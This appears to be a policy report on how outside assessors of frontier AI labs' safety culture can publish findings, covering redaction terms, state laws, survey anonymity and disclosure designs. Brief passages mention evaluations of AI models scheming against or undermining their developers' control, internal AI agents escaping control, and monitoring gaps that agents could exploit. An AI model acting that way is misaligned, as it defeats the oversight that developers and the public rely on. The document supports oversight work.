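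Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI covers six people for four months. The terms appear in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post that quotes Apollo's announcement. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right to explain working conditions "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot.

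The table compares four of these arrangements.

| | Who decides the conclusions | What the company can have removed | Can it block the whole report? | What readers learn about cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic, older terms | METR | Any part | Yes | METR said there were none |
| METR at Anthropic, November report | METR | Any non-public information | No | Whether Anthropic made cuts, and whether findings depended on what it removed |
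| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce may publish no results on internal-only models | No | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Apollo | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | No | How cuts affected the conclusions |

Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. Its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI. METR plans two assessments at the company, one of how a model behaves during a very large training run and one of the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents.

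### The case for redaction, and against it

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants the public to be able to hold it to account, but that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training methods. Its solution is to show evaluators nearly everything, including this private information, and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions for the public.

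Anthropic has compared this to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is helpful but limited. METR can publish conclusions about a named company, which bank examiners normally can't do. But bank examiners, unlike METR, have legal powers, and a bank can't ask them to leave.

One objection is that trade secrets and evidence about risk are often the same information. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. For example, the speed at which AI is improving a lab's own research is among the most important facts for judging how dangerous its next model might be, but competitors would also like to know it. A company acting in good faith can therefore remove the central evidence from a report.

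In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra objects to relying on evaluators' private judgment. Cotra argues that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young for anyone to audit it in the usual sense. Labs do not yet make standard claims that an evaluator can confirm or reject, and nobody has settled how to measure the risk, so two competent evaluators could disagree about the same records. If the records stay private, other researchers can't find out why, and the field can't develop standards that would make later evaluations more reliable.

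This objection seems at least as strong for assessments of culture. The Dutch central bank's culture findings, for example, depend on the judgment of the supervisors who were in the room. Readers would learn little from an assessor's statement that a lab has a healthy culture if they could not see any of the incidents or answers that led to it.

Telling readers about cuts helps, but probably less than the theory of unravelling suggests, because a lab has reason to withhold trade secrets whether or not they make it look good. Readers who learn that Anthropic removed important evidence know that the report is less complete, but not whether the missing evidence was alarming. An assessor could reduce this uncertainty by stating whether the cuts made the company look better, worse or neither.

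Critics have also attacked the access OpenAI offers. Altman had promised access like an employee's, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Its staff can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. He also notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise. He still welcomes the programme, because nobody forced OpenAI to start one. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, which should make it possible to judge later how serious the limits were.

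### How much of this is about culture?

These assessments mostly cover technical subjects. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them, and Transluce will examine the quality of the company's tests for deception. These projects may turn up evidence about culture, such as an alarm that nobody followed up, but the assessors do not aim to learn whether employees feel able to object to a release.

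Some of the companies' own statements go further. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can follow the decisions behind how the company builds and deploys models, speak directly to employees and "assess how a company operates". That would be a good start on a culture assessment, but the work it lists for Accenture is testing models and their safeguards. In its September principles, OpenAI asks assessors to check whether a team kept to the conditions in a safety case, the structured argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. This comes closer to assessing culture, because a team that quietly drops a condition when it becomes inconvenient has shown something about its priorities.

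An assessor who did study culture at OpenAI might have trouble publishing the results. Apollo may not publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "Employee discussions and attestation" among the protocols for the whole programme, so the other assessors may have similar terms.

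The rule makes sense in a technical review. An engineer might misremember which monitoring system covered which model, and the company can check its records before the mistake appears in print. Attestation also makes the company answerable for the statement if it turns out to be false.

In a culture assessment, the rule could defeat the purpose of the interviews. Suppose 12 of 20 engineers tell an assessor they would hesitate to delay a release over a safety concern. To publish this under Apollo's terms, the assessor could ask OpenAI to attest to it. But OpenAI's managers were not at the interviews and can't honestly confirm what the engineers think. Asking them would also reveal the engineers' answers to the people the engineers were most worried about. On a small team, managers might work out who had complained even if the assessor gave no names.

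The assessor could instead look for independent evidence. Release records might show that no engineer had delayed a launch in two years, though that could equally mean that no launch had needed delaying. An anonymous survey would be better evidence, unless the agreement treated survey answers as employee discussions. The assessor could also report that OpenAI had declined to attest to something important that staff had said. Readers would then know that there might be a problem, but not what it was.

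Employees may also be wary because OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact, for reasons that are disputed. Whatever the reason, an employee whom an embedded assessor approaches in December will probably want to know exactly what the rules allow them to say.

### Grades that no lab can veto

The Future of Life Institute avoids negotiating over publication because it doesn't need to enter the labs. Its AI Safety Index publicly grades AI companies. The Summer 2026 edition relies mostly on public information and companies' answers to a survey. No company has editorial control over the grades, and one that ignores the survey can still receive a grade. English hospitals likewise can't refuse ratings from the Care Quality Commission.

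Unlike the commission, the institute has no inspectors. It can confirm that a lab has a whistleblowing policy and compare it with other labs' policies, but it can't easily find out whether anyone dares to use the policy. Companies that answer the survey also have an incentive to make themselves look good. A low grade may reflect secrecy more than bad practice, since the graders can give little credit for work they can't see.

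The survey can still produce useful admissions. In its 2025 answers, OpenAI disclosed that it had the final say over its system cards, including their descriptions of outside tests. The cards themselves may not have made this clear. Because the Future of Life Institute published the answers, anyone can compare them with the terms of late 2026 and see that OpenAI now allows some assessors considerably more freedom.

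Public grades also put some pressure on labs to disclose more, because a lab with good practices loses marks by keeping them private. This part of the unravelling argument works best here. It works less well for culture, because the evidence that would distinguish a good lab from a bad one is mostly in people's heads and the company's internal records.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main US law on what frontier labs have to publish. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, how they use outside assessors, and how their internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must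 also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

SB 53 does not require a lab to publish the evaluators' reports. A lab could summarise its own conclusions and say that an outside organisation took part, without saying that the organisation disagreed, as long as the summary was not false or misleading. Readers could easily assume that the organisation approved.

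The law lets companies redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away. It must also keep the full version for five years, so a regulator or court can check later whether a redaction was justified. Nothing in Transluce's or Apollo's published terms gives an outside authority a similar role.

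SB 53 requires large developers to give other information to the state instead of the public. They must send California's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary of incidents without naming companies, much as the Dutch central bank does when it publishes lessons about boards.

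The provisions closest to culture concern whistleblowers. Companies may not retaliate against employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and keep the person who made the report informed of progress. The law does not require them to publish how many people use the channel or what happens after a report, although the public would learn more about a lab's culture from those figures than from most of what it does have to publish.

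Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. The companies send full reports to the European Commission's AI Office and publish summaries only when necessary to deal with the risks.

Illinois has gone further on assessment. Charnock and colleagues report that its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the section of the law that makes them publish a frontier AI framework. This removes one of the main weaknesses of voluntary assessment, since a lab can't avoid outside scrutiny just because it dislikes an assessor's terms. But the lab still hires the auditor, and the audit requirement does not by itself let the public read the auditor's evidence.

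A compliance audit would also examine only part of what a culture assessor looks for. If a lab's framework requires a safety committee to approve each release, the auditor can check the minutes and confirm that it did. But the auditor could report full compliance without asking whether anyone on the committee felt free to vote no.

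## Whom could publication of an AI lab's culture findings harm?

If an assessor asked members of a lab's safety committee whether they felt free to vote no, and several said they did not, publishing their answers would embarrass the company and might get those members into trouble, but would be of little use to a criminal or a rival lab. Harms to the public, the company and staff call for different precautions, and a good reason to keep a security flaw secret does not justify withholding the committee members' answers.

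### Harm to the public

An information hazard is a risk that true information will help someone cause harm. Most conclusions about culture carry little of this risk, because an attacker can't do much with the knowledge that engineers distrust their managers. The supporting evidence is more dangerous. To show that a team ignores warnings, an assessor might describe a weekend when nobody read the alerts about AI agents, and an attacker would then know when to strike. AI models also learn from internet text, so a detailed account of a monitoring gap could reach the kind of agents the lab is trying to monitor.

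Fixing a security gap removes most of the danger of publishing it. In March, METR found a bug in Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic fixed it in less than a day, which made a description of the bug much less useful to an attacker. Secrets about how to build better models stay valuable for longer. If a team drops a safety test because the test slows down a new training method, the finding is about the team's priorities, but a report that explains the method lets rivals copy it.

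Anthropic gave this second kind of reason for removing parts of METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the cuts hard to describe without revealing their contents.

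The remaining evidence leaves a lot of room for doubt. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly any change, to 2.9. METR's overall judgement was about two, but METR based this partly on the private evidence. It said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check whether it chose the right one.

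Redactions had mattered much less in the spring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, except where noted, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. The difference in subject could explain this without Anthropic having become more secretive. The spring report was about whether AI agents inside the companies could escape control, and rivals would probably find it more valuable to know how a lab speeds up its research. Most of what staff say about their managers has no such commercial value, so a culture assessment should need fewer redactions than the November report did.

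Redaction can also make a company look safer than it is. Before releasing its August risk report, Anthropic removed some material that Jurkovic and colleagues had read in the internal version. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may still have been right to leave the examples out, since an attacker would want to know what the monitoring misses.

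In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic why it had cut material from METR's report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. Anthropic would not give the committee the full report either. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The case for withholding the report from the committee is weaker than the case for withholding it from the public, because the committee does not develop AI models. Anthropic might reasonably have worried about leaks, but the letter did not offer the MPs a supervised reading.

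### Harm to the company

A lab could lose customers, recruits and the confidence of investors after a critical report on its culture, and it could also face lawsuits. Customers may have little reason to leave, but recruits are more likely to care. A researcher with offers from three labs may turn down the one where people are afraid to object. Those who care most about safety are the most likely to do so, and without them the lab would find it harder to improve.

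Charnock and colleagues note that developers may fear that embedded assessors will uncover improper conduct that creates legal risks. A written finding can show that managers knew about a problem. If an assessor reports in March that nobody reads the alerts, and in June an AI agent causes damage that an alert had flagged, the injured party's lawyers will ask what the company did after it received the report.

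Avoiding assessment is not a reliable defence, though. In 2021 a Delaware court allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX crashes, partly because company records showed that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board did not regularly discuss it. The case settled for $237.5 million. The board would have been in a better position if it had commissioned an assessment and acted on it, but possibly in a worse one if it had ignored the findings.

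Investors matter more as labs prepare to sell shares to the public. Reuters describes the companies as seeking trillion-dollar valuations. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that by late October Anthropic had filed an S-1, the document in which a company describes itself to US investors before a share sale. Investors who buy the shares can sue over a seriously misleading statement in such a filing, and generally do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A private assessment can therefore still affect what the company is willing to say in public. It constrains vague boasts less, such as a claim to put safety first, because American courts often dismiss these as ordinary sales talk.

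On 5 November, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1 that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models, so it did not concede METR's point about July. The timing does not prove that METR's review prompted the statement, but investors can hold a company to statements in an S-1 more easily than to those in a blog post.

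A company's reputation can suffer even when assessments of it stay private. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also object that in February the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, ranging from safety researchers to supporters of faster AI development.

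These complaints concern Anthropic's public conduct, so outsiders could make them. Mowshowitz, also an outsider, thinks the company's safety culture is relatively strong but still inadequate. Investors have little inside evidence to judge which view is closer to the truth. If Anthropic's culture is good, a published assessment would help the company more than its own assurances can.

A lab that plans to sell shares has good reason to fix its problems first. Directors sign the S-1 and can be personally liable for it, so they have a reason to ask managers what an assessor found. But a lab can also look for a more lenient assessor. Suppose its culture deserves a score of 3, and each assessor, judging honestly, is equally likely to give it a 2, a 3 or a 4. If the lab gets an informal opinion from three assessors and hires the most favourable one, it can expect a score of about 3.7 without improving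 its culture.

A lab could also keep its most troubled division out of the assessment, or schedule the visit for after the share sale. It could ask to hear the worst findings orally, so that no document exists for a court to demand. Outsiders would struggle to detect these choices, because the assessor's report may be accurate about everything it was allowed to examine. Not paying the assessor removes one reason to go easy on the lab. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no money from Anthropic for its November work, only free use of Anthropic's models. But an unpaid assessor still depends on the lab for future access.

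### Harm to staff

Published survey results can identify a critic without naming anyone. For example, all 12 members of a team might answer the question "Would you feel able to delay a release over a safety concern?" and the lab might publish the results.

| Group | People | Said yes | Number who said no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole team | 12 | 92% | 1 |
| Engineers | 4 | 75% | 1 |
| Researchers | 8 | 100% | 0 |
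| Joined in the past year | 3 | 67% | 1 |
| Joined earlier | 9 | 100% | 0 |

The critic is an engineer who joined in the past year. If the team has only one such engineer, the manager now knows who the critic is. A minimum of ten replies, like the NHS survey's, would hide every row except the one for the whole team.

Even that row helps the manager guess who said no. Suppose the manager already thought there was a 50% chance that one outspoken engineer would say no, and a 5% chance for each of the other 11 people. The odds of a no are then 1 to 1 for the outspoken engineer and 1 to 19 for each of the others. Once the manager learns that exactly one person said no, the chance that it was the outspoken engineer is 1 ÷ (1 + 11/19), or about 63%. If the manager also learns that the no came from one of the four engineers, the chance rises to 86%. A manager who sees only the first row and blames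 the outspoken engineer will be wrong more than a third of the time, so the survey can also harm someone who said yes.

Combining the team's results with those of a 200-person division would protect the critic much better, but it would hide which team has the problem. Interview quotations can also reveal who said them. If only four people witnessed an argument, a quotation about it has at most four possible sources, and colleagues may recognise someone's favourite phrase.

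Removing names from the report also doesn't help if managers already know who has been talking to the assessor. Such contact can lead to a bitter dispute, as the dismissals of three researchers at OpenAI show. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of passing secrets to METR. The link to METR comes from Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact at the company, who wrote that OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that he was dismissed for his communication with METR. Forlini reports that he also wrote, "Talking to METR was my job."

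The other two described different circumstances. Jasmine Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Wang had been given the access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it, and that she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Mikita Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. All three deny leaking to the news site The Information, which had published an article on the monitoring of OpenAI's models.

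OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said that it had investigated thoroughly and that the three had broken clear policies. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. ABC News quotes it as saying that its work requires "a high degree of trust". In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company also denies abandoning its safety commitments.

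The two sides disagree partly about whether the rules were clear. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Dated copies of the policies could settle much of that disagreement, but not whether OpenAI would have dismissed a less outspoken employee for the same conduct.

Keeping METR's report confidential would not have protected Korbak, because the trouble he describes arose from his contact with METR during the investigation. Staff need to know before the first interview what they may tell an assessor, and the letter asks OpenAI to spell this out. The letter also mentions that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on pacing AI development, which suggests many were willing to take a position before the dismissals. An assessor could ask the same people whether they would sign today.

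### Sorting six findings

The six findings in this table are invented, but a culture assessor could plausibly make any of them at a large lab.

| Finding | What to publish | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the 600 research staff would hesitate to delay a release over a safety concern | All of it | The group is large, and the figure is no use to an attacker |
| Managers approved three of the last ten releases before the safety review was finished | All of it | It is embarrassing, but it reveals no method or weakness that others could exploit |
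| A team skipped a safety test because it slowed down a new training method, which the assessor describes | General terms: the team skipped the test to save time | Rivals could copy the method |
| Alerts from one named monitoring system wait four days because too few people read them | General terms: the lab has too few people to review alerts promptly | The name and the delay would help an attacker |
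| Engineers share a password to the storage that holds an unreleased model, because the approved procedure is slow | Nothing until the lab has fixed it | Someone could use the information to steal the model |
| One member of a 12-person team says the team leader cut their bonus after they objected to a release | Nothing about the individual case | The leader would know at once who had complained |

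The finding about early approvals could hurt the company more than any other, so a company lawyer might well want to cut it first, but it is also among the easiest to justify publishing.

The password can become public once the lab has changed it and stopped people from sharing the new one. The report could then explain the finding that matters for culture, that staff had avoided a security procedure because it was too slow. Waiting offers less protection to the person who lost the bonus, who may work for the same manager for years. The assessor could take the complaint to the board if that person agrees. If people in eight teams describe similar treatment, the assessor could publish the pattern without giving details of any one case.

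Wording can also be too general. "The lab could strengthen its review process" would protect the training method in the third finding, but it would hide that people skipped a test. The public version needs to keep what the team did and why, and omit only the technical detail.

### Dangerous or merely unfavourable?

Charnock and colleagues recommend giving a developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has a similar rule. This rule works well for the early approvals, which stay in the report because they make the lab look bad but nobody could use them to break in or build a better model.

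One way to apply the rule is to ask whether the lab would still withhold the information if the result were flattering. A lab that would gladly publish that its reviewers had finished before all ten releases can't claim that the same fact becomes dangerous when the number is seven. The lab would want to keep the training method secret even if the team had done every safety test, so removing it is probably an honest redaction.

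The test fails for security findings. A lab could safely announce that staff read every alert within four minutes, but announcing a delay of four days would invite an attack. The slow response is dangerous to disclose because it is unfavourable, and the worse the lapse, the stronger the argument for hiding it. A lab could therefore follow the rule and still keep its most serious failings out of the report until it fixed them. Unless the permission to withhold expires, the rule also gives the lab a reason to delay the fixes.

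Anthropic is concerned that revealing commercial secrets could accelerate other developers. This is a safety argument if faster progress makes AI more dangerous, but any company would also say it to protect its lead. Anthropic may sincerely believe the argument and still apply it more broadly when the findings are embarrassing.

A company can also leave out something unfavourable without redacting anything. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, reported that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated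 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

The missing qualification described no method, and it is hard to see how it could have helped a rival. It was public by November, which suggests that Anthropic did not consider it very dangerous. The company did not necessarily leave it out because it was unfavourable, since people often drop qualifications when they write summaries. The public sentence was also correct on its central estimate. A rule that applies only to redactions would not cover a case like this. To catch one, an assessor would have to compare the whole public version with the private one, including the sentences that the company had rewritten.

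## Which disclosure design fits frontier AI labs?

Labs could borrow one of four disclosure designs: a confidential peer club like INPO, a regulator that publishes only general lessons like the Dutch central bank, public ratings like the CQC's, or layered disclosure. Someone outside the lab must have both the public report and the private version to compare them.

AI labs differ from nuclear plants, banks and hospitals in ways that affect all four designs. Only a few companies build the most capable models. They compete hard for customers and researchers, staff often move between them, and a description of how a lab works can be out of date within months. Governments can restrict particular models, but labs have no licensing agency that can close a badly run one, as the NRC can close a nuclear plant. Layered disclosure probably suits these conditions best, although it is untested on a lab's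 safety culture.

### A club of rivals

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) comes closest to proposing an INPO for AI. It calls US nuclear power "an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation" and argues that frontier AI faces risks like Three Mile Island, which are rare, catastrophic and sure to attract heavy press coverage. Such an event would damage the whole industry's reputation, so each lab has a reason to care how its rivals behave.

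That is plausible for a catastrophe, but less so for smaller failures, after which a lab's rivals may gain customers and hire its researchers. If chief executives saw each other's culture grades at an annual meeting, as INPO's members do, they would be tempted to use them against each other. A ban on this would be hard to enforce, because a recruiter could simply suggest that a candidate ask the other lab about its last assessment.

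A lab is also unlikely to let a rival's engineers inspect its offices, as nuclear plants do when INPO visits, even though those engineers would be the quickest to notice a weak excuse. Former employees of other labs could do this instead after a waiting period, but few people have the right experience.

Even INPO has trouble recruiting new companies. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported that several nuclear startups were balking at joining. AI labs would be starting a new club without INPO's record or an insurer that made membership hard to avoid.

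*Who Can Say No?* (2026), which proposes that labs accept bank-style supervision by contract, offers a more encouraging precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks supervised one another through the clearing house where they settled payments. When rumours spread about a member, the clearing house examined it, published the findings, and suspended or expelled banks that failed the examination. Competitors can therefore run an association that publishes bad news about its members. But banks needed the clearing house for their daily business, so expulsion was a serious penalty. Labs would face no comparable penalty unless insurers or suppliers of computing power refused to deal with those that left the association.

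### General lessons from five companies

A regulator that publishes only general lessons would struggle to conceal which lab it was describing. Suppose it examines five labs and reports that managers at one of them approved releases before the safety reviews were finished. The report alone doesn't identify the lab, but the other four can each truthfully say it wasn't them, and after four denials readers know which lab it was. This is the unravelling described earlier, and it happens here without any lab releasing its assessment.

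The regulator could forbid labs to comment, but it would be harder to silence people who had worked at two of the labs and could rule both out, or to stop customers from asking each lab for a private assurance.

Averages can also reveal an individual lab's results. Suppose four labs survey their staff and the regulator reports that, on average, 70% would feel able to delay a release over a safety concern. A fifth lab joins the following year, and the average falls to 66%. If the first four labs' results have not changed, the new lab's figure is 5 × 66 − 4 × 70, or 50%. The regulator could publish a range or combine several years, but the results would then be vaguer or older. It could also add smaller AI companies to the sample, which would hide the frontier labs better but reveal less about them.

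A confidential government system may not publish even general lessons. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticised the White House's framework for evaluating frontier models, relying on a report about its terms. According to that report, the government will not reveal which companies the framework covers, what criteria it uses or which "trusted partners" get early access to models. People outside the process have to take the word of the government and the companies. A secret assessment of safety culture would have the same weakness.

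If the public sees nothing about named labs, the regulator has to apply nearly all the pressure. *Who Can Say No?* describes how this failed at Credit Suisse. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, had broad powers, used many of them and raised concerns about the bank for years. It never took its strongest measure, and the bank collapsed over a weekend. FINMA later said its powers needed strengthening. An AI regulator that could not close a lab would start from a weaker position than FINMA's.

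### Public ratings

Rivalry and staff mobility make a peer club harder to run, but they could make public ratings more effective, because recruiters will show job candidates a rival's poor culture grade. With only five labs, people could also remember the whole ranking.

Evidence about a lab's safety culture is hard to get. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which graded companies on their published policies, gave xAI 50% for strong risk culture and noted that its policy mentioned employee surveys. But the passage it quoted describes surveys about employees' predictions of AI progress, not about whether they feel able to raise concerns. xAI got 75% for its speak-up culture because it promised anonymous reporting and whistleblower protection. Such promises are worth having, but a company could make them even if its employees were afraid to speak up.

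An assessor with access could do better, but published criticism may still have little effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) looked for public evidence that AI companies act on what outsiders find. Its researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, and judged that 179 involved a significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. They also found policy responses to 40 of the 211 findings they could track, only one of which involved binding action.

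The companies' record is probably better than the study shows, since they may fix problems quietly or without crediting the evaluator. The study also covers tests of AI models, where the remedy is often clearer than it would be for culture. Still, it suggests that before starting work, an assessor should get the lab to agree to answer each serious finding in public.

### What researchers have proposed

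Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessors publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They want enough detail for outsiders to check the assessors' reasoning, and they think labs' systems change too fast for occasional reports to give lasting assurance. Each report would list the recommendations the lab had not yet addressed. The lab would publish a plan, with reasons for any recommendation it declined, and report on its progress. This would help with the missing responses the Belfer Center found.

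Their minimum programme covers the monitoring of AI agents, security controls on them, and whether models have the goals their developers intended. Quarterly reports suit those subjects better than culture. Suppose a lab publishes survey results for a team of 20, four of whom would hesitate to report a problem. A new person joins, and the next quarter's results show five out of 21. If nobody else has changed their mind, the team leader has learned what the newcomer thinks. This will happen more often if staff turnover is higher or the lab publishes more frequently. An annual culture survey, with private checks on unfixed findings in between, would be safer.

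Brundage and colleagues discuss culture more directly and describe it as changing more slowly than software. They favour layered disclosure because many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind their conclusions, and the conclusions to lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. A culture report could lapse if the lab replaced its chief executive, or if it doubled its staff, since at least half of the employees would then have arrived after the interviews. The CQC's oldest grades might have misled fewer people under such a rule.

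Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes public reports built around specific safety claims by the developer, which the evaluator tries to verify or disprove. Apollo wrote the principles for scheming, in which an AI model covertly works against its developer, so they address the behaviour of models rather than staff. The method could still work for safety culture. If a lab claims that any engineer can delay a release, the assessor can look for engineers who tried and find out what happened to them. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions.

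Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make outsiders' access to labs produce useful results. The distinction between access and evidence matters for culture, because an assessor can attend months of meetings without learning what people are afraid to say in them. A public summary should therefore report what access the lab gave, how many people the assessor interviewed, who chose them and how many declined.

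Other proposals come close to the subject without focusing on it. The AI Evaluator Forum wants several organisations to examine each lab, including its oversight and operational practices, but its letter does not mention culture by name. The Forum also says its conditions should become standardised and enforced, which would spare each assessor from negotiating them alone. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood and Williams, 2025) considers how an outsider could check whether a company follows its own safety framework. For each practical question, including what to disclose, it offers a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach. A lab nervous about publication could start with the minimalist one, though a compliance review would cover only part of its culture.

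Research that borrows from nuclear power often concentrates on risk management, liability law and incident reporting, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Ortega, one of the researchers it covers, recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. A lab and its assessor could similarly agree before the first interview on what makes a finding serious and what would count as fixing it.

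### One finding through a year

Larkfield, an invented lab with 2,000 employees, agrees to a layered assessment that combines several of these proposals. The assessor picks interviewees from a complete staff list, which includes people who left during the past year, and keeps their testimony private. The full findings go to Larkfield's board and to a public body that must keep them confidential. The public gets a summary with the lab's reply. Larkfield has until the end of September to fix any serious finding, and the assessor then has 30 days to decide whether it has. If it hasn't, the assessor publishes the details.

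| When | What happens | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| January | Fourteen of 60 interviewees mention safety objections that somebody marked as resolved without replying | That an assessment is under way |
| February | The assessor checks the log and finds that 15 of last year's 40 objections were closed without a reply, four of them after the model's release | Nothing new |
| March | Larkfield finds emails that answer three of the 15. The board and the public body receive the corrected finding | Nothing new |
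| April | The assessor publishes the summary. Larkfield promises to answer every objection | That there is one serious finding, about how the lab handles safety objections, and when the deadline is |
| October | Larkfield has answered all 22 new objections, but 17 of the replies are identical, and staff say nobody discussed their concerns. The assessor decides that the problem remains | The figures, the identical replies and Larkfield's response |
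| The next January | A reviewer who reports to the board now handles objections. Nine of the ten latest received a reasoned answer, and two delayed a release | That the assessor considers the problem fixed |

The assessor learned from the interviews where to look, then found evidence it could publish in the log. Citing the log protects the 14 people who mentioned the problem, as long as the report leaves out individual objections that colleagues might recognise. It would also help under terms like Apollo's at OpenAI, which restrict the use of what employees say.

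In March, Larkfield's managers also ask the assessor to write that they handled the objections "informally". The assessor corrects the figure but keeps its own wording, because the managers can't show that anyone dealt with the other 12. Without a rule that separates factual errors from changes of tone, the discussion could go on for weeks and leave the finding much weaker.

The April summary avoids the ambiguous silence that the 12-month rule for auditors allows. Larkfield's staff and customers know in April that the problem exists and that they will hear more by the end of October. The summary should also confirm that it leaves out nothing worse.

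Six months is a reasonable limit for Larkfield because it only has to change how it treats objections, rather than its whole culture, and because a lab may release several models in a year. The assessor could allow longer for a finding such as widespread distrust of managers, and set dates by which the lab must show progress.

The last row of the table is optimistic. After the bad publicity in October, Larkfield could have ended the agreement.

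### Will labs and their staff cooperate?

Labs can refuse layered disclosure, and because there are so few of them, each refusal is a serious loss. In the earlier model, confidential assessment gets 32% of problems fixed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that under layered disclosure the assessor learns of 70% of problems and labs fix 60% of those, which is 42% of all problems. If five labs have equally many problems and one refuses, the overall share fixed drops to about 34%, still slightly better than under confidentiality. If two refuse, it drops to 25%. The labs that refuse will probably be the ones with the most to hide.

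Anthropic and OpenAI already let outsiders publish conclusions about their models without a company veto. Customers could add pressure too. Brundage and colleagues, for example, suggest that governments require audits of the AI developers they buy from.

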